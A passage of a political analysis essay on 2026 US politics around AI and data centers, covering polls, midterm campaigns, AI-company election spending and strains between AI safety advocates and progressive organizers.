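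In Congress, one attempt to win easy credit with a weak bill failed. House Democrats overwhelmingly backed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Common Dreams dismissed as a set of nonbinding suggestions about electricity costs. Senator Chuck Schumer called it a "fraud" and rallied Democrats to kill it. People who cared about electricity costs were organized enough to notice that the bill was weak and make supporting it embarrassing. Safety advocates have few supporters of that kind, so a weak law on AI models would be easier to pass off as a strong one. This is a reason to build a popular base, even if Masley is right about the risk of getting the wrong law first.

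Sanders went on to seek a halt to AI after calling for the moratorium. But he had warned about losing control of AI from the start, and a politician who took up data centers because of a poll might stop at that issue. The polls can't settle whether safety advocates gain from the alliance either. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a data center with guardrails and one with no rules, and guardrails won by 74 percent to 6. A useful poll would have voters choose between a candidate who wants a moratorium and one who wants audits of frontier models.

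### The midterms and AI company money

In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro and his Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, each ran advertisements attacking the other's past support for data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Quinnipiac poll in July had found that 56 percent of voters approved of Shapiro but only 24 percent approved of how he handled data centers. He issued his order the next month. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott reversed his position on data centers during the campaign under pressure from his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, but lost to her.

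These reversals show that politicians feared the issue, but they are weaker evidence that it decided votes. In a Siena poll taken shortly before Democrats won both chambers of Congress, voters said the economy and foreign policy mattered more, and they trusted Republicans over Democrats on data centers by 42 percent to 40. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026) found that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December but far below the shares for jobs and the cost of living. Many trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers. Safety advocates who tie themselves to one party's electoral success may therefore lose the other party's voters and gain little in return.

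AI companies and their backers spent heavily to prevent a populist result. Leading the Future, the political fund that OpenAI's president supports, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring and claimed $140 million. Innovation Council Action, which President Trump's AI adviser endorsed, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans, according to Transformer. Common Dreams says primary voters elected opponents of data centers despite the industry's spending, though it does not list the races.

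Election spending by Anthropic, which presents itself as the company that takes safety seriously, did the most damage to a possible alliance. Transformer reported that safety advocates clashed with progressives in the North Carolina and California primaries over candidates who gave little weight to the risk of extinction. The reader who urged trades with the left wrote that informed progressives would distrust Anthropic "forever" after it helped defeat Nida Allam, a progressive running for Congress in North Carolina. He also knew progressives who liked Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, while OpenAI was spending against him, but felt neutral once Anthropic began funding his campaign.

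One reader's account of his friends is weak evidence, but Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has said much the same. He accused traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people committed to a pause. Many safety groups take no money from Anthropic, but an organizer in Durham may not know that. The organizer may also not care, since Coefficient Giving funds both safety research and the abundance movement that organizers distrust. Similarly, several child safety groups left a coalition on AI and children when they learned that OpenAI was funding it.

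The reader proposed that Anthropic match OpenAI's spending dollar for dollar in each race, canceling it out, and stop picking winners. Doing so would have meant giving up the chance to elect anyone, including legislators like Bores who write safety laws, in return for the goodwill of people who may never make those laws their top priority.
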